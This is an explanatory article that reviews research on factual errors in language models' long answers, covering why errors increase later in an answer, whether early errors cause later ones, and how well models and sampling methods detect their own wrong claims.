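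Browsing greatly narrows the difference in accuracy between well-known and obscure subjects when the facts are on ordinary web pages. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was 0.7% on broad concepts and 1.0% on biographies. Browsing can help much less when the facts are deep inside a paper, as with the research questions in HalluHard.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, reduces errors in OpenAI's newer models. In HalluHard, it lowered GPT-5's average error rate from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%. Most of GPT-5.2's gain came from law, where the rate fell by 13 points, while in medicine the rate rose by about one point.

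Reasoning helped with the other three languages but raised the share of flawed Python answers from 29% to 35% for GPT-5 and from 23% to 30% for GPT-5.2. Each figure comes from about 150 answers, so either rise alone could be due to chance, but the share rose for both models.

Reasoning alone doesn't make a model more accurate. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, offers the same model with and without reasoning, and it averaged 76.8% with reasoning and 75.8% without. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got about four times as many of its biography claims wrong as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason. Training seems to matter more, and OpenAI made reducing factual errors one of its main aims in training GPT-5.

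Reasoning also makes answers longer and more detailed, which gives a model more chances to make mistakes. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 cited 882 different sources with reasoning and 647 without it, but its failure rate was still lower with reasoning. Increasing reasoning effort further doesn't reliably help.

The advantage of reasoning may be shrinking in the newest models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra improved most over GPT-5.6 Sol at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least and which people use when they want a quick reply. Fortune noted that the scores in OpenAI's launch post for Astra are "the maximum at any effort", so they come from the best setting for each test, which may not be the one a user has chosen.

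## Why do errors increase later in an answer?

Several studies have found that the opening of a long answer is the most accurate part and that unsupported claims become more common further on, a pattern that an average error rate doesn't show. Researchers disagree about the cause. A model may build on its earlier mistakes, become less accurate as the preceding text gets longer, or use up the facts it learned well and move on to ones it learned poorly.

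### Accuracy by position in six models from 2024

Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, tracked accuracy from the first sentence of an answer to the last. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large for biographies of 500 people. They discarded refusals, then scored 100 randomly chosen biographies per model with FActScore. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 41 (Claude 3 Opus) to 68 (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Newer models have since superseded all six.

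They computed each model's curve in four steps:

1. For each sentence, calculate the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports.
2. Divide the sentence's number by the number of sentences in the answer. The third sentence of six has a relative position of 50%.
3. Sort the sentences from all answers into five groups, from 0–20% to 80–100%.
4. Average the shares within each group.

Every sentence has equal weight, so one with a single claim affects the curve as much as one with eight.

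Precision was highest at the start of the answers. Tu and colleagues found the same pattern in the human labels that Min and colleagues collected for ChatGPT and Perplexity AI in 2023, so the automated verifier didn't cause it. But a biography usually opens with a birth date, a nationality and an occupation, which are the easiest facts to get right, so early and late facts differ in kind as well as in position.

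### The same precision with more unsupported claims

For the two Mistral models, precision barely changed between the start and end of an answer, yet the number of unsupported claims rose considerably. This can happen if later sentences contain more claims. The example below uses invented numbers for a ten-sentence answer.

| Part of the answer | Sentences | Claims per sentence | Supported | Unsupported | Precision |
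|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Last fifth | 2 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 75% |

The last fifth of an answer contains 50% more unsupported claims than the first fifth, but a claim there is as likely to be supported as one in the first. The Mistral result is therefore a reason to check the end of an answer more carefully, but it is not evidence that the models became less accurate as they wrote.

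Grouping sentences by their relative position may also exaggerate the rise. In an answer of six sentences, the relative positions are 17%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83% and 100%, so the first fifth contains one sentence and the last fifth contains two. In an answer of twelve, the first fifth contains two and the last contains three. Tu and colleagues don't say whether they counted the total unsupported claims in each fifth or the number per sentence. If they used totals, the last fifth would tend to have more unsupported claims even if later sentences were no worse than earlier ones. Counting per sentence would avoid this problem. The precision curves aren't affected because they are averages.

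### Wikipedia passages in the prompt

If models make more errors later in an answer because they lack the facts, supplying the facts should help. Tu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro relevant Wikipedia passages along with each request for a biography. Both models then made far fewer unsupported claims, but the number still rose towards the end of the biography.

In one published example, most of Gemini's biography of the journalist Jessie Mae Brown Beavers closely follows the supplied passages. It ends with the claim that her legacy "continues to inspire aspiring journalists and advocates alike", which the passages don't mention. FActScore also extracts claims from closing sentences like this, so part of the rise in errors late in an answer may come from how chat models tend to end biographies.

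Tu and colleagues think the remaining rise is probably due to earlier errors causing later ones, since the model had the relevant facts in front of it. They also note that the models' ability to judge their own claims hardly changed over the course of an answer. But they didn't vary the number of early errors, so their experiment can't show that those errors caused later ones. It also doesn't rule out a shortage of facts, because a model can run out of facts from a short Wikipedia article, just as it can run out of facts from memory, and then start to embellish.

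### Three explanations tested on GPT-4o

Zhao and colleagues tested each of the three explanations in a separate experiment, using an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They first confirmed that longer answers are less accurate. When they varied only the requested length, the precision of biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

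GPT-4o's accuracy seems to drop soon after the opening and then change little, at least within 500 words. If a 200-word biography is a 100-word biography with more added, and claims increase in proportion to words, the second hundred words must have been about 90% accurate to bring the average down to 92.2%. By the same reasoning, the next three hundred words were about 89% accurate. Precision by sentence followed a similar pattern, at 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across all sentences after the first.

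To test whether early errors cause later ones, Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of each biography false and had GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they moved Harrison Ford's birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. To test whether length itself causes errors, they had GPT-4o write a section of varying length on the person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career. They scored only the career section. To test whether the model runs out of reliable facts, they compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words split between two topics. They combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length.

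| Explanation | Comparison | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier errors cause later ones | All later sentences, after a true or a falsified opening | 90.8% and 91.2% |
| Long text does harm | Career section, after about 100 or 400 words on early life | 92.5% and 92.3% |
| The model runs out of good facts | 400 words on one topic, or 200 words on each of two (early life and career) | 86.0% and 88.3% |

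Only the last comparison shows a clear difference. The other two pairs of topics gave similar results, and two topics scored at most 2.9 points higher than one. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the long-text test with personal life as the first topic, precision in the career section rose slightly as the first section grew. They conclude that the main cause is running out of reliable facts, which they call *facts exhaustion*. They accept that errors also have a small, short-lived effect on later claims, because neighbouring claims are weakly correlated.

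The evidence against the other two explanations has limits. Few facts about an actor depend on his exact birthday, so a wrong date is likely to cause few other errors. A false occupation or a confusion with someone else might cause far more. Also, 500 words is short for a model that can process a whole book, and the experiment doesn't cover answers of several thousand words.

The evidence for exhaustion is indirect, because nobody can inspect GPT-4o to see which facts it has learned well. One of the paper's own examples fits the theory poorly. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrongly wrote that he became chief justice of a state's high court in 2009. Its 100-word biography dated the same appointment to February 2010. Since both biographies covered the appointment, the error in the longer one didn't come from moving on to a more obscure fact.

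### Do newer models show the same rise?

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described below plots the precision of a recent commercial model's factual answers against position in the answer. The closest, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), tests eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families. A Claude model with web search labelled the claims. Chakrabarti fitted a statistical model that estimates the share of unsupported claims at the start and end of an answer, while allowing some answers to be worse than others throughout.

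The share rose in almost every test. The rise relative to the starting rate was much greater for bigger models, and Chakrabarti concludes from this that they are less reliable. The table shows the Qwen3 models' results on an extended version of the LongFact prompts. The last two columns are calculated from the published starting rates and relative rises.

| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Rise in points |
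|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 87% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 97% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 153% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

The largest model was the most accurate at both the start and end of the answer. Its error rate rose by a large proportion mainly because it started low, and the smallest model's rose by a small proportion partly because most of its claims were unsupported from the start. In percentage points, the rise doesn't grow with model size beyond the 1.7B model. The results are good evidence that recent open-weight models still make more errors later in an answer, but weak evidence that the increase is worse in larger models.

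*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of answers in one of its datasets. Most of those answers were short, and too few had more than twelve claims to support firm conclusions about longer answers. The difference in length can't fully explain the disagreement with Chakrabarti, who found a rise even in biographies that averaged about eight claims. The rise may depend on the questions and on how the evaluator defines an error.

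### Do early errors cause later ones?

Chakrabarti disagrees with Zhao and colleagues about the cause. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, an unsupported claim was 1.1 times as likely to follow another unsupported claim as a supported one for the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.7 times as likely for the 8B model. One error may lead to the next, or difficult facts may come in groups. For example, a paragraph about someone's little-known first job may contain several errors with a common cause.

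To investigate the cause, Chakrabarti had a larger model follow the answer as the smaller one wrote it. Where the two disagreed strongly, the method made the smaller model less likely to pick words on which the disagreement was unusually large or small. It kept the average disagreement the same to stop the smaller model from simply copying the larger one. In the rest of the answer, the share of unsupported claims fell by 35% to 74%, depending on the model. This shows that intervening after a first error can prevent many later ones. It is less clear that the first error caused the later ones, because some of the larger model's knowledge may still reach the smaller one through the choice of which words to discourage.

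Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested a simpler intervention on 111 answers in which one of three models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue. The share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced further errors about as much, so the truth of the replacement seems to have made little difference. The models had made the first error because they didn't know the fact. When asked about it on its own, they answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases.

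Part of the improvement probably comes from Sadi and colleagues keeping only answers in which the model had built on its mistake, since almost any new continuation was likely to contain fewer errors. Still, the same selection gave early errors a better chance to spread than they had in Zhao and colleagues' test.

Another way to separate the explanations is to let the user choose the facts, so that the model can't begin with the ones it knows best. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) gave 16 small open-weight models 600 prompts, each asking for five specific facts about one topic. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Running out of well-known facts doesn't easily explain this drop, but the order of the questions might, because a language model wrote the five questions for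 each topic and may have started with the obvious ones.

ul Islam and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped to 24% after three wrong answers in a row and climbed to 57% after four right ones. They see this as evidence that errors and successes build on themselves. However, half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed. Four right answers in a row are a sign that the topic is well known, so the fifth would probably be right more often in any case.

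The cleanest evidence that errors can spread comes from tasks that involve no factual knowledge. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including the commercial GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as multiplying matrices and predicting a program's output. Each task has one right answer, so no verifier is needed. The models were less accurate later in their output. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which compares the output with the right answer item by item. If a model skips one item, most of the items after it count as wrong.

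Amit and colleagues avoided much of this problem in an experiment where a model had to swap A with T and C with G in DNA sequences. They edited letters the model had already written, either adding errors or correcting them, and then had it write the next letter. Added errors made the next letter more likely to be wrong, and corrections made it less likely, though by a smaller amount. The error rate over the whole output so far mattered about twice as much as the rate in the last ten letters. Length itself also reduced accuracy, but 95% of that reduction had occurred by about the 67th letter.

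A model can't run out of knowledge in this pattern-copying task, so both of the explanations that Zhao and colleagues rejected must be real in some settings. It is less certain how much they matter for factual prose, because a sentence in a biography depends far less on the previous sentence than a letter in a pattern depends on the previous letters. For biographies, the direct test still supports the explanation that models run out of knowledge. Early errors probably matter most when later claims depend on them.

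### Errors from one answer to the next

Errors can spread further in a conversation than in a single answer, because the model rereads its own earlier answers each time it replies. In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates in law, medicine and research rose from one answer to the next within a conversation.

Fan and colleagues think the models were repeating their own mistakes. They tested this only on research questions, by counting how many of the wrong references in the first answers reappeared in later ones.

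| Model | Wrong references in first answers | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Models sometimes repeat wrong references, but not often enough to explain many of their later errors. Even GPT-5.2 repeated only one in five, and it still had a lower overall error rate on research questions than the DeepSeek models, which repeated far fewer. An early mistake could also lead to later errors without reappearing word for word, for example by steering the conversation towards a study that doesn't exist, and a count of repeated references would miss this.

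*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) looks for such indirect links in the work of agents that write research reports. It connects two errors when the later one seems to follow from the earlier. For Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the process. This is only weak evidence that early mistakes are especially harmful, because an early error leaves more time for another to follow. If errors were spread evenly and the links joined random pairs, the earlier error of each pair would fall in the first third 56% of the time.

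In programming, HalluHard's hallucination rates fell from one answer to the next. Fan and colleagues observe that these conversations often start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer chances to invent code. The difficulty of the follow-up questions may therefore matter more than the number of earlier answers. In law or medicine, a narrower question may increase errors because it calls for a more specific case or guideline that the model knows less well, which would be a form of exhaustion over the whole conversation. Asking a model the same follow-up questions in a fresh conversation would show how much of the rise comes from the questions and how much from the model's earlier mistakes.

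## Can a model tell which of its own claims are wrong?

Models can only partly tell which of their own claims are wrong. When asked about their own long answers, they do somewhat better than guessing but still accept many false claims. In a 2026 comparison, whether a model repeated a claim when it answered the same question afresh was a more reliable sign that the claim was right than the model's own judgment. A model that could reliably spot its own errors could leave them out without needing a search engine or a reference text.

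### Early tests on short answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic's language models grade their own answers. The models had up to 52 billion parameters and most were not trained as chat assistants, so the results are not a guide to current products.

The model first answered a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. It then received the question again with its own answer marked as a proposed answer, and chose between "True" and "False". The researchers recorded the probability it gave to "True", which they call P(True).

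When P(True) was above 50%, the answer was much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. The exact probabilities were less reliable. A model is *well calibrated* if about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right, and so on for other levels. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated.

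A model's own answers are probably the hardest for it to judge. It tends to write answers that it rates as plausible, so it tends to rate its mistakes as plausible too. Answers from smaller models were easier to judge for models of every size. Showing a model five of its own attempts at once helped it judge short answers, but helped less with long ones. The long answers were computer programs and worked maths solutions, each either right or wrong as a whole, so the study did not test prose that mixes true and false claims.

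Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right. They measured these predictions by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right receives a higher score than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. After training on trivia questions alone, the largest model reached 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on story completion, so its ability to predict its own errors carried over to some tasks much better than to others.

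### Self-Known and Self-Unknown

Tu and colleagues asked models about single claims from biographies they had written. They used two scores:

- Self-Known (SK) = supported claims that the model judges correct / all supported claims
- Self-Unknown (SU) = unsupported claims that the model judges incorrect / all unsupported claims

Suppose the model that wrote the Ellingsen biography accepts four of its five supported claims. Of its two unsupported claims, it rejects the one about Copenhagen and accepts the one about bees. Its SK is 80% and its SU is 50%. If Ellingsen did keep bees, the model was right to accept that claim, but it counts as a failure under SU because the encyclopedia doesn't mention the bees. Even a model that judged every claim correctly could therefore score below 100% on SU.

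Neither score means much without the other. A model that accepts every claim has an SK of 100% and an SU of 0%, and one that rejects every claim has the reverse. A model that accepts 70% of its claims at random has an SK of about 70% and an SU of about 30%. In all three cases the scores add up to 100%, so a simple measure of self-knowledge is

SK + SU − 1

which is zero for a model whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. It is the same quantity as a verifier's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, with the model acting as its own verifier.

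### Three ways to ask

In 2023, Min and colleagues paid people to label the claims in 183 ChatGPT biographies. Tu and colleagues tried three question formats on these biographies. For the second and third, GPT-4 Turbo turned each claim into a question and a short answer.

| Format | What the model receives | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | "Lanny Flaherty is an American." | True, false |
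| Question with a proposed answer | "What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?" Proposed answer: "American" | True, false |
| The same with an extra option | The same question and proposed answer | True, false, none of the above |

The first two formats gave similar results. In the third, ChatGPT no longer accepted many of the supported claims it had accepted in the other two, and this happened more often with claims late in a biography. Its verdicts on unsupported claims hardly changed.

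Tu and colleagues interpret this to mean that ChatGPT had accepted some true claims without being certain of them, and that the extra option revealed this uncertainty. They therefore consider the third format the best test of a model's knowledge, and used it for all their later experiments. The rise towards the end of a biography fits this interpretation, since later facts tend to be more obscure.

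The lack of change on unsupported claims fits less well with the idea that the extra option revealed doubt. If it did, it should have affected false claims at least as much as true ones. Tu and colleagues take the low rate of change to mean that ChatGPT consistently judged these claims incorrect. But they counted only changes from "correct" to "incorrect", so the rate would also be low if ChatGPT had wrongly accepted the claims in both formats. In that case, the third format made ChatGPT less accurate, because it rejected more true claims without rejecting more false ones.

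The extra option may also change the replies for reasons unrelated to doubt. "None of the above" makes little sense after "true" and "false", since a proposed answer should be one or the other. Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing the last choice in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" greatly reduced accuracy and calibration, and that even 20 examples did not help. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the problem persists in newer models. Across 28 models, performance fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was the right answer, regardless of model size. Both studies suggest that the option disrupts replies, but the models in them struggled to choose it when it was right, which doesn't explain why ChatGPT became less likely to accept true claims.

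Some rejections may result from converting claims into questions. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had trouble with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. A model that knows this could reasonably hesitate to accept "actor" as the answer, particularly when it has a third choice.

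A simple control would be to add a meaningless third option and see whether ChatGPT rejects as many true claims. Another would be to ask each question without proposing an answer. If ChatGPT then answers incorrectly where it had rejected a true claim, hidden doubt becomes a much more likely explanation.

### Scores for the models of 2024

With the third format, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus generally had SK scores of only about 50%, meaning they rejected roughly half of the supported claims they had written. Their SU scores were well above zero, so they also rejected some of their unsupported claims. If a model's SK is 50%, its verdicts are informative only if its SU is above 50%.

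When Tu and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro relevant Wikipedia passages to write from, its biographies became more accurate, but its SK fell considerably and its SU rose. The follow-up questions did not include the passages, so Gemini had to judge facts taken from them by memory alone. It may never have learned those facts, and it seems to have rejected many of them. The two scores therefore measure what a model remembers as well as how well it recognizes its own errors. A chat product that searches the web for an answer and then checks its claims without the search results could reject correct claims in the same way.

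### A formula for accuracy

Tu and colleagues also propose a formula that links the two scores to factual precision:

precision = (1 − SU) / (2 − SU − SK)

It follows from adding up the claims that a model accepts. Let p be the share of claims that are supported.

1. The model accepts a share SK of its supported claims, which is SK × p of all claims.
2. It accepts a share 1 − SU of its unsupported claims, which is (1 − SU) × (1 − p) of all claims.
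3. Together it accepts SK × p + (1 − SU) × (1 − p). This is the law of total probability.
4. Assume that the share it accepts equals the share that is supported, so p = SK × p + (1 − SU) × (1 − p).
5. Solving for p gives the formula.

The fourth step is the weak one because it requires the model to accept the right number of claims, though not necessarily the right claims. Tu and colleagues derive the formula differently and also assume that right and wrong text are about equally probable under the model, but the derivation above doesn't need that assumption.

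The table applies the formula to 100 claims, of which 80 are true and supported and 20 are false and unsupported. The right result is always 0.80.

| The model's verdicts | SK | SU | Claims accepted | Formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 70 true and 10 false claims | 0.875 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Accepts 70 true and 2 false claims | 0.875 | 0.9 | 72 | 0.44 |
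| Accepts only the 80 true claims | 1 | 1 | 80 | 0/0, undefined |
| Accepts 80 claims at random | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the model accepts exactly 80 claims, so the assumption holds and the formula works. A model that accepts every claim appears perfectly accurate. In the third row, the model judges its claims far better than in the first, catching 18 of the 20 false ones instead of 10, but the formula cuts its estimated precision almost in half. With perfect self-knowledge, the equation in step 4 becomes p = p, which is true for any precision. The last row shows that random verdicts give exactly the right result as long as the model accepts the right number of claims.

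Tu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They state that the formula assumes no overconfidence, and that the share of claims a model believes may be well above the share that is right. When it is, the formula overstates precision. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, cites research showing that modern models are often systematically overconfident, and that reinforcement learning, a standard stage of their training, can make this worse.

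The main evidence for the formula is that its estimates for ChatGPT closely match the human labels throughout a biography. But calculating SK and SU requires already knowing which claims are supported, so the formula cannot measure accuracy independently. The match shows only that ChatGPT, asked in the third format, accepted about as many claims as people had marked as supported. The match may also depend on that format, because the extra option makes ChatGPT accept fewer claims.

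The formula is also hard to reconcile with SK scores of about 50%. At that level it can't give a precision above 67%, even when SU is zero. A precision of 60% requires an SU of 25%, which would mean that the model accepts 75% of its unsupported claims but only 50% of its supported ones, so reversing its verdicts would work better than following them. For any model that is right more than half the time and has an SK of 50%, either the formula is wrong or the third format gives verdicts that are worse than chance.

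### Why a high Self-Unknown score can go with low accuracy

Tu and colleagues report that models with a higher SU tended to have lower factual precision, and that a higher SK went with higher precision. The first result seems strange, since recognizing errors should be good. The formula reproduces it, but only because of the assumption in step 4. If a model rejects more false claims while SK stays the same, it accepts fewer claims overall, and the formula then gives a lower estimate of how many are true.

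A model could produce this pattern even if it couldn't tell which of its claims were wrong. Suppose 80% of its claims about famous people are right and it accepts a random 80% of them, while both figures are 40% for obscure people. Its SU is then 20% for famous people and 60% for obscure ones, so SU is higher where accuracy is lower. The model accepts fewer claims on subjects where it is less accurate, but within a biography it is as likely to accept a wrong claim as a right one.

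A selection effect may also lower SU. A model that leaves out the claims it identifies as false will write accurate answers, and most of the remaining errors will be claims it classifies as true.

The reported link is therefore reasonable evidence that models judge their own claims more cautiously where they are less accurate. It doesn't show that recognizing more errors lowers accuracy, or that developers should aim for a low SU. The experiment with Wikipedia passages is a clear exception, because SU rose and SK fell while the biographies became more accurate.

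### Asking models directly

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, tested whether letting a model reason before it gives a verdict helps. They had each model paraphrase true sentences and then make false versions by changing one detail, such as a musician's nationality from Scottish to Irish. The same model then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

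| Model and method | False sentences caught | True sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, immediate answer | 21.9% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning first | 58.2% | 89% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate answer | 23.3% | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 58.4% | 90% |

Reasoning more than doubled the share of errors caught but also caused more false alarms. Without it, both models accepted nearly every sentence. From GPT-3.5 Turbo's immediate verdicts, the formula would give a precision of 95%, although half of the sentences were false by design.

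Both models are old, and current commercial models may well do better because they often reason before they answer. But errors that a model makes on request may be easier to spot than errors it makes naturally. Kadotani and colleagues tested how realistic the errors were by hiding the changed detail and having the model fill it in. The model chose the same false detail 3.2% of the time, which is about four times the chance rate but still means that it would not normally have made most of these errors.

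When it reasoned first, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the errors about geography and companies, but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It also did better on subjects with more Wikipedia page views. If these results hold for errors that models make on their own, models are worst at checking themselves on the obscure subjects where they make the most mistakes.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test. Two open-weight Llama models each wrote an answer and were then asked, in the same conversation, whether a particular sentence in it contained a hallucination. AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on short trivia answers but only between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers, even though the long-answer test left out sentences that mixed right and wrong details. The larger model did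 better than the smaller one. Training the models specifically for this task barely helped.

Part of the difference between short and long answers may come from the labels. A language model could mark the trivia answers against a known solution, but for long answers a Claude model had to search the web for each name, date or citation. In a test with planted errors, Claude missed about 19% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. These labeling errors make any method look worse on long answers, but they can't account for the whole drop, because another method did well with labels from the same source.

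That method used *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it writes. On the larger Llama model's LongFact answers, probes scored 0.87 to 0.90 at telling supported details from unsupported ones. The better probe caught 72% of the unsupported details and wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. So the model's internal activity contains information about errors that is mostly missing from its direct answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), drawing on other research, similarly attributes the poor quality of stated confidence to a failure to read out a signal that exists inside the model.

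A probe trained on one model's answers worked nearly as well on other models' answers, so it may have learned what invented details generally look like rather than what a model knows about itself. Users of commercial products can't run probes, although the developers can.

The form of the question may matter too. Liu, Guo and colleagues, in *Long-form Hallucination Detection with Self-elicitation*, argue that judging statements in isolation loses context. Obeso and colleagues likewise got better results when they asked about whole sentences rather than single details. Tu and colleagues used bare claims, so their results may understate what a model can recognize.

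Models' imperfect judgments of their own answers can still help train them. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used Llama models' self-evaluations as a training signal and reported substantially better accuracy on TruthfulQA and on biographies.

### Comparing repeated answers

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between asking a model how likely a claim is to be right and estimating this by sampling several answers and measuring how well they agree. The reasoning behind sampling is that a model will keep repeating a fact it has learned well, whereas its guesses will vary.

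Bouchard and colleagues compared many such methods on biographies and on short accounts of chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The one they recommend works as follows:

1. Save the model's answer, then have the model answer the same prompt ten more times.
2. Split the original answer into claims.
3. For each claim and each new answer, use a small language model to estimate the probability that the new answer implies the claim.
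4. Average the ten probabilities to get the claim's score.

If nine of ten new biographies say Ellingsen came from Bergen, that claim scores about 0.9. If only two say she studied at Copenhagen, that claim scores about 0.2. The method needs no web search and no access to the model's internals, so anyone can use it on a commercial model. It requires generating extra answers, but five work nearly as well as ten.

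The table compares this score with stated confidence, which is the model's own rating of how sure it is of each claim. All figures except those in the first column are AUROC.

| Model | Precision, biographies | Repeated answers, biographies | Stated confidence, biographies | Repeated answers, science and geography | Stated confidence, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
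| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69% | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Repeated answers were better than the model's stated confidence at identifying wrong claims in all ten comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.17 on biographies and by less on the other subjects. More elaborate methods were at most 0.01 better. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the results may differ for newer ones.

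On biographies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse than the smaller Flash at judging its own claims with both methods, and GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4o mini. This seems to contradict the finding that larger Llama models judge themselves better, but larger models make errors that are harder to spot. Labeling errors may also contribute. Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check each claim against a Wikipedia article, so some claims marked as wrong were probably true but missing from the article. This problem affects accurate models more.

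The scores are useful for filtering out wrong claims. Removing the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims raised precision from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removes about 23 of the 28 wrong ones, but also about 27 of the 72 right ones. If a model had only one wrong claim in a hundred, the same filter would remove at least 49 right claims and at most one wrong one.

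Many of the discarded claims are probably true but minor. A fact that the model mentions in only two of ten biographies gets a low score even if it is correct. Bouchard and colleagues tried a version that lowers a claim's score only when another answer contradicts it. That version did worse for every model, so how often a model mentions a fact helps predict whether the fact is right. Filtering this way therefore tends to leave only the best-known facts. Bouchard and colleagues warn that a filtered answer may seem more confident than the original, because it omits the doubtful claims instead of marking them.

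The scores work better for ranking claims than as probabilities. On biographies, the recommended score differed from the actual share of correct claims by 10 to 15 percentage points on average, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean a claim has an 80% chance of being correct.

Comparing repeated answers also can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. If all ten new biographies wrongly place Ellingsen at Copenhagen, the claim still gets a score close to 1. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists this as a basic weakness of the approach, since a model that is confident of a false claim will keep repeating it.

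On hard questions with short answers, no method has a clear advantage. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Correctness had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement between repeated answers, 0.21 with stated confidence and 0.19 with P(True), but with so few questions these differences could easily be due to chance. The model also got nearly all of a set of 50 competition maths problems wrong. It gave a usable confidence rating for only three of the 50, and those ratings averaged 92%.

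## Do models hold back or express doubt when they do not know?

A model may write an error in its answer even if it can recognize that error when asked about it. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A reader could tell that it was guessing only by comparing the replies.

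Self-Known and Self-Unknown scores measure how a model judges its claims after it has written them. Readers benefit only if the model acts on that judgment while writing, by declining to answer or by leaving out the parts it does not know.

### Why guessing pays

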